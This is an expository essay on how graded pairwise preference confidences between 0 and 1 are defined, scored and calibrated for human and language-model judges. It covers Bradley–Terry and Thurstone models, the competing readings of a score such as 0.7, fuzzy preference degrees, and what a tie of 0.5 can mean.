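# Graded pairwise preference judgments: how confidence scores between 0 and 1 are defined, scored and calibrated

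## Comparing two outputs and reporting a number

In a graded pairwise preference judgment, a judge reads a prompt and two answers from a generative model, then reports on a scale from 0 to 1 how confident it is that the first answer is better, instead of only naming a winner. The judge is sometimes a person but increasingly another language model, largely because models are cheaper. For AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for chat models, 1,000 human judgments cost $300, while the same number from GPT-4 cost $13.60.

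### The parts of the task

Google Cloud's *Run AutoSxS pipeline to perform pairwise model-based evaluation* is the manual for a tool in which one language model compares the answers of two others. An example prompt in the manual asks which material is the hardest. If one model answers "Diamond" and the other writes a full sentence, adding that diamond is harder than steel or titanium, both are right, so the verdict depends on the criterion. AutoSxS judges answers to questions partly on how comprehensive they are, which favours the sentence. Its criteria for summaries include brevity, which would probably favour the single word.

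In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone made it the first requirement of any comparison that the experimenter specify what the judge is comparing. Instructions to annotators still differ on what that should be. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) tells annotators to judge the content of a response and disregard its presentation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human preferences, lets major differences in readability and formatting justify the top grade, "much better". A conscientious annotator could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same pair under the two sets of instructions.

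The task consists of a prompt, two outputs, a criterion, a judge, an answer format and a use. Leaderboards are the most visible use. AlpacaEval compares each model's answers with those of one fixed reference model and reports a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model under test. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) instead compares every pair of systems on every shared task, in both orders, and converts the wins into a strength score for each system. Developers also use judges to pick the best of several answers to one prompt. Comparisons serve as training data too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a preference dataset as usually holding triples of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

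A judge could also score each answer separately, but there are practical reasons to compare pairs. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, notes that people evaluate tastes, odours and sounds more easily when they face few samples at a time. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators of aesthetic quality agreed better with the group's ranking when they compared pairs (correlations from 0.78 to 0.92) than when they rated items singly (0.71 to 0.87). Part of the reason may be that people use rating scales very differently. One annotator's average rating was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. Two language-model judges in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) were also more accurate at comparing than at scoring. The stronger one gave so many 0s and 9s that half of the pairs it scored were tied.

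A comparison can produce a winner even when the two answers are nearly equal. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), when models scored each answer separately on a ten-point scale, GPT-4o-mini's scores for the two answers differed by 0.19 points on average and GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.36. Neither model's scores favoured one side to a statistically significant degree. When the same models had to compare the answers directly, they still picked winners, and on many of the questions where the answers were nearly tied, the winner was unstable.

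### Answer formats

This problem is worst under forced choice, where the judge must name A or B. Someone who sees only the letter cannot tell whether that output won overwhelmingly or the judge guessed.

Allowing ties recovers some of the information that forced choice discards. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two models. Among closely matched models the median tie rate was 21.1 per cent, and ties became rarer as the gap between the models grew. Forced choice would have recorded each of those ties as a vote for one of the models. However, judges differ in how often they choose a tie (between 0 and 25.7 per cent of the time in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*) and in what they mean by it. Allowing ties also doesn't distinguish narrow wins from clear ones.

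Worded grades distinguish large wins from small ones. Annotators for *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model of that name, could rate either output "much better" or "slightly better", or choose "Tie". These labels are ordered, but they don't show how much further "much better" is from a tie than "slightly better" is. Even carefully defined grades can overlap. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reserves "better" for a difference of one or two points in overall helpfulness and "much better" for a difference of at least two, so a difference of exactly two points fits both. A grade also describes the size of a difference, and a judge can be quite certain of a small one, such as a single spelling mistake. The judge prompt in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) has the judge give a worded grade and, separately, its confidence that the judgment is accurate.

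Reporting confidence as a number from 0 to 1 makes it possible to measure how much it differs between pairs. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a population of annotators that splits 50/50 on one pair and 80/20 on another, a difference that a probability preserves but a single verdict hides. A user can also set thresholds, for example by sending every pair scored between 0.4 and 0.6 to a human expert. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways to get the number: asking for it directly, averaging repeated verdicts, or using the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers.

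The scale is coarser in practice than it looks. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three language models score 15,406 single answers from 0 to 100. The models used only 33 to 37 of the 101 available values, and between 75 and almost 100 per cent of their scores were multiples of five. By the researchers' measure, this was equivalent to using 7 to 12 levels equally often, two or three times as many as with a five-point scale. The study covered only scores for single answers, but I would expect similar rounding when a model writes out a confidence for a pair.

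The value of finer formats depends on the use. *Command A* found that counting the strength of each preference left the ranking of models unchanged in its leaderboard-style comparisons, though it reports that the grades helped annotators feel confident in their ratings. The format matters less when scores are averaged over hundreds of prompts than when they are used to pick one answer to one prompt. When the judges in Gondara and colleagues' study could only accept or reject each answer, answers tied for the top score in 77 to 78 per cent of prompts, and the choice between them was random. On the 0–100 scale, this happened in 40 to 47 per cent of prompts.

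### Which way the number runs

We write c(A,B) for the judge's confidence that A is better than B. A value of 1 means full confidence in A, 0 means full confidence in B, and 0.5 favours neither. Similarly, c(B,A) is the confidence that B is better than A, which equals 1 − c(A,B) if the judge is coherent.

Microsoft's *Grader*, a tool for comparing two runs of an AI system, also gives higher scores when A is better. It converts "slightly-better" for A to 0.75 and "much-better" to 1.0. Readers still have to check what A and B stand for. In *Grader*, A is typically the old version and B the new one, so a high score usually means the new version was judged worse.

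Other conventions are common. Li and colleagues train their judges to write the probability that B is better, which is the reverse. LangCheck, an open-source evaluation library, also codes a win for A as 0 and a win for B as 1, with 0.5 for a tie. *MaRGen* (2025), which compares machine-written market research reports, uses 1, 0 and −1 for win, tie and loss. In the input to AlpacaEval's scoring function, 0 means a draw, 1 a win for the reference model and 2 a win for the tested model. AutoSxS reports the winner in one column and its confidence in that choice in another.

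| What the judge or tool reports | Used by | Conversion to c(A,B) | c(A,B) = 0.7 would appear as |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, the confidence that B is better | Li and colleagues | 1 − p | 0.3 |
| a winner, and w, the confidence in that winner | Google Cloud | w if the winner is A, 1 − w if it is B | A, 0.7 |
| m = 1, 0 or −1 for A winning, a tie, B winning | *MaRGen* | (m + 1)/2 | 1 |
| 2, 0 or 1 for A winning, a draw, B winning (A is the tested model) | AlpacaEval | 1, 0.5 or 0 | 2 |

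The last two rows lose information on the way, because a three-valued code has no place for 0.7 and can only store a win.

Confidence in the winner, w, is probably the easiest convention to misread. If AutoSxS returns "Model B" with a confidence of 0.9, then c(A,B) is 0.1, and anyone who reads the confidence column as c(A,B) will count a strong vote for B as a strong vote for A. With two options, a coherent judge's w is between 0.5 and 1, since a judge less than 0.5 confident in its choice should have chosen the other answer. So w is the larger of c(A,B) and 1 − c(A,B).

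Software does not always keep confidence within that range. LangCheck can report a confidence with its verdict, computed from the probabilities a model gives to "A" and "B" as the first token of its reply. The code averages these over several simulated annotators and keeps the larger average, without rescaling the two to add up to 1. If "A" gets 0.45, "B" gets 0.35 and other words get the rest, the reported confidence is 0.45, which would mean a slight preference for B if read as c(A,B). Dividing 0.45 by the sum of the two gives the intended figure, about 0.56 for A. The code also obtains the confidence separately from the verdict and does not store which output it belongs to, so in principle the two can disagree.

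### Strengths and log-odds

The standard way to connect a confidence for a pair with the quality of each item is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item a positive strength s and sets the probability that A wins against B to

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}.$$

If output A has strength 4 and output B has strength 1, A wins with probability 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Strengths of 8 and 2 give the same probability, because it depends only on the ratio.

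The ratio is easier to handle as a logarithm. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and under the Bradley–Terry model they equal the difference between the logarithms of the two strengths. In the example, ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 − ln 1 ≈ 1.39. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts 1.39 back to 0.8. Even odds have log-odds of 0, and swapping A and B only changes the sign, so a probability of 0.2 has log-odds of −1.39.

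Log-odds stretch the ends of the confidence scale. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 0.4 to the log-odds, while moving from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about 2.4. At exactly 0 or 1 the log-odds are infinite, and no finite strengths produce such a confidence. This matters when choosing a number for each label. Microsoft assigns "much-better" a 1.0, which has no finite log-odds, whereas Gondara and colleagues gave a strong win log-odds of 2, a probability of 0.88.

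For a single pair, the model can match any confidence strictly between 0 and 1 with some ratio of strengths. It becomes restrictive when one strength per item has to account for several comparisons. Bradley works through a taste test of four variants of a product, in which the first variant won 28 of its 140 comparisons with the second, or 0.20. The strengths that best fit the whole test are 0.108 for the first and 0.519 for the second, which give the first a 0.17 probability of winning. Nobody had compared the third variant with the fourth, but their strengths, 0.229 and 0.143, give the third a 0.62 probability of winning.

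### From taste tests to language models

Thurstone measured qualities such as the excellence of handwriting and children's drawings. Observers had to say which of two specimens was better, with no "equal" allowed, and Thurstone converted the proportion of wins into a distance on a scale. His conversion uses the normal distribution, while the model Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 uses the logistic distribution. Bradley reports that the two methods give very similar results. He credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with using the Bradley–Terry model first, for chess, in 1929.

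In this early work, a fraction such as 0.8 summarized many forced choices, and no judge reported it. Pooling those choices can hide disagreement between judges. In one of Bradley and Terry's examples, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One taster chose the first diet in 1 of the 10 comparisons that included it and the other chose it in 7 of 10, so the pooled figure of 0.4 describes neither taster.

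The method reached language models through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour. The researchers stored each verdict as a distribution over the two clips, split evenly when the person found them equally good, and used the Bradley–Terry model to learn a reward from the verdicts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied human preferences to text, including summaries. Today's reward models score an answer by how much people would like it. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this score serves as the logarithm of a Bradley–Terry strength.

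### Three answers to one prompt

One example will recur. A language model has written three answers, A, B and C, to the same prompt, and a judge compares them two at a time under a single criterion. It reports

- c(A,B) = 0.7
- c(B,C) = 0.7
- c(A,C) = 0.6

These three numbers will prove awkward.

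## What a confidence of 0.7 can mean

The judge in the example preferred A to B with a confidence of 0.7. That number could be a prediction of someone else's verdict, an estimate of how many people prefer A, a measure of how much better A is, or a forecast of what the judge would do if it had to choose again. These four values are nearly equal for some pairs, but for others a number that is right on one reading is badly wrong on another.

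### Four readings

On the reference reading, 0.7 is the probability that the reference label favours A. This probability depends on how the label is produced. If exactly 70 per cent of a large population prefers A, the label favours A with probability 0.7 when it is the choice of one random member, 0.78 when it is the majority vote of three random members, and 1 when it is the majority vote of the whole population. A single pair cannot show that a confidence of 0.7 was wrong, because either label was possible, but many pairs can. If the label favours A in only half of the many pairs to which a judge gives 0.7, the judge is overconfident.

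On the share reading, 0.7 means that 70 per cent of a stated population would prefer A. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines this share as the probability that a random annotator from the population prefers the first response to the second, given the prompt. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same quantity and treats each annotator's label as a random draw from the population. On this reading, a poll about a single pair can show that the number is wrong. If only 45 of 100 random members prefer A, the true share is almost certainly not 0.7. Polling four members would not be enough, because even with a true share of 0.7, two or fewer of them would prefer A about a third of the time.

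On the strength reading, 0.7 is the size of the gap in quality, on a scale where 0.5 is no gap and 1 is the largest gap in A's favour. The judge may be certain that the gap is this size. Testing the score requires a separate measure of the gap, such as willingness to pay. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked annotators how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If a judge gives one pair 0.7 and another 0.9, but people would pay more for the improvement in the 0.7 pair, the judge has ranked the gaps in the wrong order.

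A confidence of 0.7 in A can mean that the same judge would choose A 70 per cent of the time if it compared the two answers afresh. Thurstone's law was originally about this case, in which one observer compares each pair enough times to give a proportion. Repeating the comparison tests whether a score has this meaning. If a language model reports 0.7 but picks A in 98 of 100 fresh runs, its score is not the frequency with which it chooses A. People are harder to test because they remember what they chose last time.

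### Three cases that separate the readings

If two texts are identical except for one typo in B, almost everyone prefers A and would choose it again if asked, and A is also better by any sensible reference. But the gap in quality is tiny, so the strength of the preference is barely above 0.5.

Suppose two poems are in opposed styles, and half of all readers love A and dislike B, while the other half feel the reverse. The share of readers who prefer A is 0.5, although hardly any reader is undecided. A reader who loves A strongly prefers it and would choose it every time.

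Finally, suppose a judge compares two long proofs and cannot follow either. Proof A is correct and proof B contains a fatal error. The gap in quality is as large as it could be, but an honest judge should put the probability that an expert favours A at about 0.5. Its repeat frequency could be anything. It will choose A about half the time if it guesses at random, but it will choose B every time if it always prefers the more fluent proof and B is more fluent.

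| Case | Matches the reference | Share of people | Strength | Same judge again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typo in B | near 1 | near 1 | just above 0.5 | near 1 |
| Opposed poems, judged by someone who loves A | 0.5 if the reference is a random reader's choice | 0.5 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Proofs the judge cannot follow, A correct | about 0.5 | near 1 among experts, unclear among others | near 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |

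Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Both improvements would win nearly 100 per cent of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model, which infers the gap in quality from the frequency of wins, would treat them as equally important. If one model avoids the medical error and another has slightly better style on two other prompts, the second model wins two of the three comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only the winner of each comparison can always find the model its developer would most prefer.

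To address this, they collected over 25,000 judgments of willingness to pay. The amounts were hypothetical, and the judgments took annotators roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than naming a winner. In one pair with a high value of 6.34, the worse answer was just a spreadsheet error message. In another with a low value of 0.13, both answers were accurate and the better one was somewhat more formal and informative. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on winners alone. It had the advantage of training on the quantity it had to predict, but the difference should have been small if winners already contained the same information.

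Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic one. This is weaker evidence, because the model requires the noise within each pair to be logistic but doesn't restrict how the gaps vary from pair to pair.

The share of annotators who choose a label can also overstate how confident they are. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, imagine that every annotator is 51 per cent sure that an image belongs to one class and 49 per cent sure it belongs to another. If each may give only one label, they all choose the first class, and its share is 1 even though every annotator is almost undecided.

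### Thurstone's argument for a single number

Despite these cases, there is a respectable argument that one number can serve for all four readings. In Thurstone's model it runs as follows:

1. Quality is a single quantity, so every answer has a position on one scale.
2. Judges perceive that position with noise. An answer seems a little better on some occasions and a little worse on others.
3. The noise is alike for all pairs.
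4. So the probability of choosing A rises with the gap between A and B, in the same way for every pair.

In symbols, let S be an answer's position, σ the standard deviation of its noise, and r the correlation between the noise in A and the noise in B during one comparison. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \Phi\left(\frac{S_A - S_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right).$$

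If σ is the same for all answers and r is zero, the denominator is always 1.41σ, so a repeat frequency of 0.7 always corresponds to a strength, or gap, of 0.74σ. If other people are also noisy observers of the same scale, the share who choose A will be 70 per cent. If the reference label comes from one of those people, A matches it with probability 0.7.

If the reference is the true order of the two answers, and A is better, then a perfect reference ranks A higher with probability 1. The 0.7 is then only the probability that a single noisy judgment gets the order right.

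The poems suggest that quality is not a single quantity. Thurstone thought it safe to extend the model from one observer to a group only when the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of the specimen. Halpern and colleagues object on similar grounds that the Bradley–Terry model treats annotators as interchangeable sensors of a single value system. A defender of the single scale can narrow the question to one criterion or one reader, since someone who trades imagery against rhythm consistently still has a single scale, even if nobody else shares it. This preserves the link between the strength of that reader's preference and how often they would repeat the choice, but it no longer gives the share of people who prefer each poem, which was the reason for asking many people.

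A judge's errors are not always random noise. A judge who always falls for fluent writing makes the same mistake every time, and repeating the comparison won't reveal it. Thurstone's answer is that the scale measures perceived excellence, which he describes as an artificial construct defined by the judgments themselves. On his account, a fluent but wrong proof does sit higher on that judge's scale. I think this answer is coherent but has a serious drawback, because the number can no longer be used to tell which proof is correct.

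Some noise also comes from careless annotators rather than from the answers. In Liu and colleagues' model, an annotator pays attention to some comparisons and picks at random between the two answers in the rest. Suppose 90 per cent of the population prefers A, but annotators are careless on half of their comparisons. A will receive 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 of the votes. Someone who knows the rate of carelessness can work back to 0.9. The rate is hard to measure because a preference usually has no true label to check against, so Liu and colleagues propose monitoring how consistent annotators are with themselves.

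Thurstone himself questioned the assumption that noise is the same for all pairs. If it varies, the same preference rate can reflect different gaps in quality. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone (1927) imagines three handwriting specimens, each with one and a half times the noise of the one before. Observers prefer the second to the first 71 per cent of the time, and the third to the second equally often, although the gap between the second and third is 50 per cent larger. Equal gaps can also produce different preference rates. A specimen might beat another 90 to 95 per cent of the time if observers agree about its excellence, but only 70 to 80 per cent if they don't, even if its average excellence is the same. Thurstone thought equal noise was plausible for lifting weights but doubtful for English compositions, which are much closer to the outputs of a language model.

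In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone develops a way to estimate the noise instead of assuming it, and a criterion for deciding whether a set of data permits the simpler assumption. If the correlation is the same for every pair, five specimens are enough in principle, because they provide ten proportions for nine unknowns.

This reply does not cover the typo, because a judge's impressions of two nearly identical texts are correlated. The texts share almost everything that makes those impressions fluctuate, so a generous mood raises both. Let r be the correlation, and suppose the gap between the texts is 0.2σ. The better text wins 56 per cent of the time if the two are unrelated and r is 0, but 98 per cent of the time if r is 0.995. Thurstone saw that r could differ from pair to pair, but then every new proportion would add a new unknown, making the problem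 insoluble, so he had to assume that r was practically constant.

In theory, the probability keeps rising as the gap between two answers grows, but near the top the rise is too small to see. Under equal noise, a gap of 3.3σ produces a win rate of 99 per cent, and a gap of 4.4σ produces 99.9 per cent. Even at the smaller gap, 100 votes will be unanimous more than a third of the time. For answers to the same prompt, one can measure a large gap indirectly by finding intermediate answers and adding up the smaller gaps between them. This doesn't help to compare a medical error on one prompt with a typo on another, because nobody compares answers across prompts.

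The argument is strongest for cases such as summaries of one article, where similar readers judge on one criterion and the summaries are neither nearly identical nor hugely different in quality. In other cases, it is safer to choose one meaning for the score and measure that.

### Strength as a degree

A separate tradition in decision theory scores preferences from 0 to 1 without treating the scores as probabilities. It grew out of fuzzy sets, which allow partial membership. For example, a man of 1.80 metres might belong to the set of tall men to degree 0.7. This number describes the extent to which he counts as tall, not the probability that he is tall. Measuring him to the millimetre would not change the 0.7, because no relevant fact is unknown.

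Tanino's *Fuzzy preference orderings in group decision making* (1984) applies this to comparisons. It represents a person's preferences as a matrix in which each entry, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the person prefers one alternative to another. The *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) still defines the matrix in much the same way. An entry above 0.5 favours the first alternative, 0.5 means indifference, and in the usual version the entries for A over B and B over A add up to 1. Such a matrix looks the same as a table of c(A,B) values.

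Degrees of preference can distinguish situations in which the shares are identical. *Preferences and Consistency Issues in Group Decision Making*, by Chiclana, Herrera-Viedma and colleagues, gives an example from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. One expert ranks three alternatives x, y, z and another ranks them z, y, x. The experts disagree on every pair, so all the shares are 0.5. But y is a sensible compromise if both experts consider it nearly as good as their favourite, and not if both consider it nearly as bad as their last choice.

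Chiclana and colleagues describe two ways to interpret a preference degree r of 0.7, both of which go back to Tanino. The first treats the distance from 0.5, here 0.2, as the intensity of the preference, and requires intensities to add up along a chain of comparisons. The second treats r/(1 − r) as a ratio, so that 0.7 makes A about 2.3 times as good as B, and requires the ratios to multiply along the chain. The ratio version has the same algebra as the Bradley–Terry model, where p/(1 − p) is the ratio of the strengths, but it involves no chance.

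The two versions can give the same number different meanings. *Least Absolute Deviation Utility for Trapezoidal Fuzzy Preference Relations* (2025) converts the additive scale to ratios with the formula 9^(2r − 1), which caps them at 9. A degree of 0.75 becomes "3 times" under both this formula and r/(1 − r), but a degree of 0.9 becomes 5.8 times under the formula and 9 times under r/(1 − r).

The additive rule can also give degrees outside the 0-to-1 scale. If the degree is 0.75 for x over y and 0.9 for y over z, the intensities of 0.25 and 0.4 add up to 0.65, which would put x over z at 1.15. Chiclana and colleagues regard this as a conflict between the consistency rule and the scale, and suggest using the multiplicative rule instead, which gives 0.96.

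Two other objections concern the numbers. Barrett and Salles, in *Social Choice with Fuzzy Preferences*, question whether the degree of preference for A over B and the degree for B over A must add up to 1. A listener may to some extent prefer one recording of Beethoven's *Grosse Fuge* for its energy and another for its poetry. Both degrees can be substantial, whereas the probabilities that each recording is the better one cannot add up to more than 1. Barrett and Salles also quote the logician Alasdair Urquhart, who finds it artificial to attach a precise number to a vague sentence such as "Picasso's Guernica is beautiful". One remedy is to replace the numbers with ordered words like "a little" and "much", but this brings back the problem of how far apart the grades are.

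Calling the number a degree doesn't fully settle its meaning either. *A Fuzzy Preference Model in Decision Making* allows it to be the strength of a preference or the degree of confidence that one alternative is preferred. These are different quantities, as the typo shows. Chiclana and colleagues call values above 0.5 an "uncertain preference" in one place and an intensity in another.

### Shares without a single scale

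Halpern and colleagues formalize the reading of 0.7 as a share in more recent work on reward models. In a standard reward model, each answer has one score, and a 70/30 split is noise around the gap between the two scores. Halpern and colleagues instead fit a set of reward functions, each of which ranks one answer in every pair above the other. If seven of ten equally weighted functions score A above B, the pair gets a value of 0.7.

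More generally, each function has a weight and the weights add up to 1. Let p̂ be the total weight of the functions that prefer A and p* the share of annotators who do. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{p} - p^*)^2\right] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the average runs over prompts and pairs of answers. Perfect pairwise calibration means that the two shares are equal on practically every pair.

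A small set of reward functions can approximate the share of a population that prefers one response to another. If we draw k annotators at random and represent each with a reward function that matches their preferences, the share of functions preferring that response has a mean squared error of at most 1/(4k). So 25 functions are enough to keep this error (ε) to 0.01, a typical error of about ten percentage points. The proof shows that a good set exists but gives no practical way to build one, because nobody can observe an annotator's complete reward function. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard in general, even with a single prompt and known shares.

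Halpern and colleagues build a set of eight reward models one at a time. They train the first, starting from Llama-3-8B, on the fractions of annotators who preferred each answer. They train each later model on the remaining error, then readjust all the weights. They tried this on four datasets with several verdicts per pair.

| Dataset | Pairs | Verdicts per pair (average) | Average share on the majority's side |
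|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

The verdicts in PersonalLLM come from ten existing reward models, while those in the other three datasets come from people. On all four datasets, two to four models were enough to achieve a lower squared error on new prompts than any single deterministic reward could, and the gains tapered off at around six models. The models ranked answers differently from one another, though they differed least on Reddit TL;DR, the smallest dataset.

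The comparison is easy to win because a deterministic reward can only answer 0 or 1. On a pair that splits 70/30, its best answer is 1, which has a squared error of 0.09. A constant answer of 0.5 would have an error of only 0.04. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model doesn't have this limit, since it can output 0.7 if its score difference is read as a probability. The results therefore show that a few deterministic rewards together can reproduce much of the disagreement among annotators, but not that they do so better than one well-fitted probability.

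The targets are also noisy. With four annotators and a true share of 0.7, the observed share has a standard deviation of 0.23. Halpern and colleagues show that this noise adds a constant to the expected error, which makes every set of reward functions look worse than it is but doesn't affect comparisons between them.

Even with perfect pairwise calibration, we can't infer which groups of annotators produced the votes. Suppose every pair among A, B and C splits 50/50. Half of the population might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Or half might rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. The pairwise shares are identical, but B is nobody's favourite in the first population and half the people's favourite in the second. The fitted functions are therefore one possible explanation of the votes and may not correspond to real groups of people.

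### Wording the question

The question "How confident are you that A is better?" is ambiguous, because a judge could answer with the chance that an expert would agree or with the strength of its own feeling. The following wordings are more specific.

| Reading | Question |
|---|---|
| Reference | An expert has checked both answers and named the better one. What is the probability that the expert named A? |
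| Share | Out of 100 adults who use this product, how many would prefer A? |
| Strength | Where does the difference in quality fall, from 0 (B is far better) through 0.5 (no difference) to 1 (A is far better)? |
| Repeat | If you compared these answers again with no memory of today, what is the probability that you would choose A? |

In these questions, "an expert" should mean whoever supplies the reference labels, and "adults who use this product" should mean the population the developer cares about. The strength question needs examples of what counts as "far better", or each judge will use their own scale. Asking about willingness to pay partly avoids this problem because people share a sense of what a dollar is worth, though they differ in how much they can spend.

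There is some evidence that individuals can estimate how a group's votes would split. Collins and colleagues asked 248 people to label blurry images with probabilities and to consider how "100 crowdsourced workers" would respond. Averaging the answers of about six people per image gave results similar to the vote shares of about 51 people who had each chosen one label. This may not carry over to preferences. A blurry image makes everyone unsure for the same reason, so one person's doubt is a good guide to how much people will disagree. With the two poems, a reader who feels no doubt could estimate the split correctly only by knowing that half of the other readers feel the opposite.

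A confidence of 0.7 can mean that a language model would prefer the same item in 70% of repeated comparisons. It is usually better to measure this frequency directly, for example by running the comparison 50 times, than to ask the model for it, because the model's answer is only a prediction of its own behaviour.

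## What a tie means

A confidence of 0.5 is at least as ambiguous as a confidence of 0.7, because people and software use it for very different situations. For example, if the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and both answers are "Canberra", a judge will call it a tie. If both answers are "Sydney", many judges will call that a tie too, and a dataset may store 0.5 for each pair. A developer would want to know which it was, because only the wrong answers need work.

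### Seven ways to get 0.5

| State | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | Both answers are "Canberra" | Any real improvement to one answer breaks the tie |
| A gap too small to matter | One answer has a stray double space | A larger improvement breaks the tie |
| No idea | Two proofs that the judge cannot follow | An expert, or more time, settles it |
| Incomparable merits | One answer is brief, the other thorough | Neither more information nor a small improvement settles it |
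| Both bad | Both answers are "Sydney" | Asking whether either answer is acceptable |
| A split panel | Half of the readers love each poem | The individual votes |
| A verdict that flips with order | The judge picks whichever answer comes first | Showing the pair in both orders |

When a panel splits evenly or a judge flips its verdict, the 0.5 comes from averaging several verdicts. For example, a judge that picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first has given two decisive verdicts, possibly both with high confidence.

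"Both bad" is unusual because it describes the quality of the two answers but leaves open how they compare. If two answers to a medical question are both wrong, but one is harmless and the other dangerous, a judge could sensibly call both bad and still report c(A,B) = 0.9.

Taken literally, c(A,B) has no room for ties. A judge who is certain that two answers are equally good has no confidence that A is better and none that B is, so c(A,B) and c(B,A) should both be 0. The usual 0.5 comes from a convention that gives each side half of the probability of a tie:

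$$c(A,B) = P(A \text{ better}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie}).$$

Under this convention, a score of 0.5 can come from a judge who is certain of a tie or from one who rules out a tie and thinks each answer is equally likely to be better. Distinguishing the two requires asking for the probability of a tie as a second number.

### The small-improvement test

Philosophers have a test for whether a tie is really an equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* introduces it with an example from Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, but to many people it still doesn't. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. In general form, with A+ for a slightly improved A, it runs:

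1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either.

The last step holds because anything better than A is also better than anything equal to A. The idea is older than Raz's example. Leonard Savage hinted at a version for preferences in 1954, and Duncan Luce published one in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

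The test is easy to run on model outputs. Suppose a judge reports 0.5 for a thorough answer A against a brief answer B, and we correct a spelling mistake in A to get A+. If A and B were equally good, c(A+,B) should be as high as c(A+,A). If the judge gives 0.95 for A+ over A but only 0.52 for A+ over B, the tie did not mean that A and B were equally good. If the judge is noisy, each comparison needs several runs before a difference like this means much.

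A failed equality does not yet show that the merits are incomparable, because the judge may simply ignore small gaps. Imagine quality on a single scale and a judge who calls any gap of up to 1 point a tie. Let A be at 0 and B at 0.9. Improving A to 1.1 makes it noticeably better than before, but it is still only 0.2 above B, so the judge reports another tie. (Such thresholds also allow chains in which A ties with B and B ties with C, yet A beats C.)

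Running the test in both directions solves this problem. The judge compares an improved A with the original B, and an improved B with the original A, where each improvement is larger than the threshold. One of the two answers was originally at least as good as the other, so improving that one must produce a gap above the threshold. In the example, B rises from 0.9 to at least 1.9 and beats A. If the judge still calls both comparisons ties, yet prefers each improved answer to its original, then a single scale with a fixed threshold cannot explain the verdicts.

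Ignorance can still explain a tie that persists when one option is slightly improved. A judge who cannot follow either of two proofs will give about 0.5, and correcting a misprint in the title of proof A will barely change that score, since the valid proof is better regardless of its title. Some philosophers think all apparent failures of comparison arise this way, and that we could rank everything if we knew enough.

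Vagueness is another possible explanation. "Better", like "bald", may have borderline cases, where it is neither true nor false that the brief answer is better. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument does not distinguish this kind of indeterminacy from incomparability in a stricter sense. Derek Parfit proposed that two items can be only roughly equal, in which case a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other.

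*The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) defends a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, called "on a par". In Chang's example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and their achievements are too different to be exactly equal, but the two can still be compared. To show this, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and a small step along a single dimension shouldn't make two people incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

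When a judge reports a tie, the useful distinction is whether it comes from ignorance or from something else. More time, a reference answer or an expert's notes will often break a tie that comes from ignorance. Vagueness, rough equality, parity and incomparability would all lead the judge to the same refusal to choose, so further comparisons of A, A+ and B can't show which of them explains the tie.

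### How datasets record ties

The early preference-training system in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* distinguished ties from pairs that people could not compare. People could mark two clips as equally good, which gave the pair an even label, or say that they were unable to compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out of the database.

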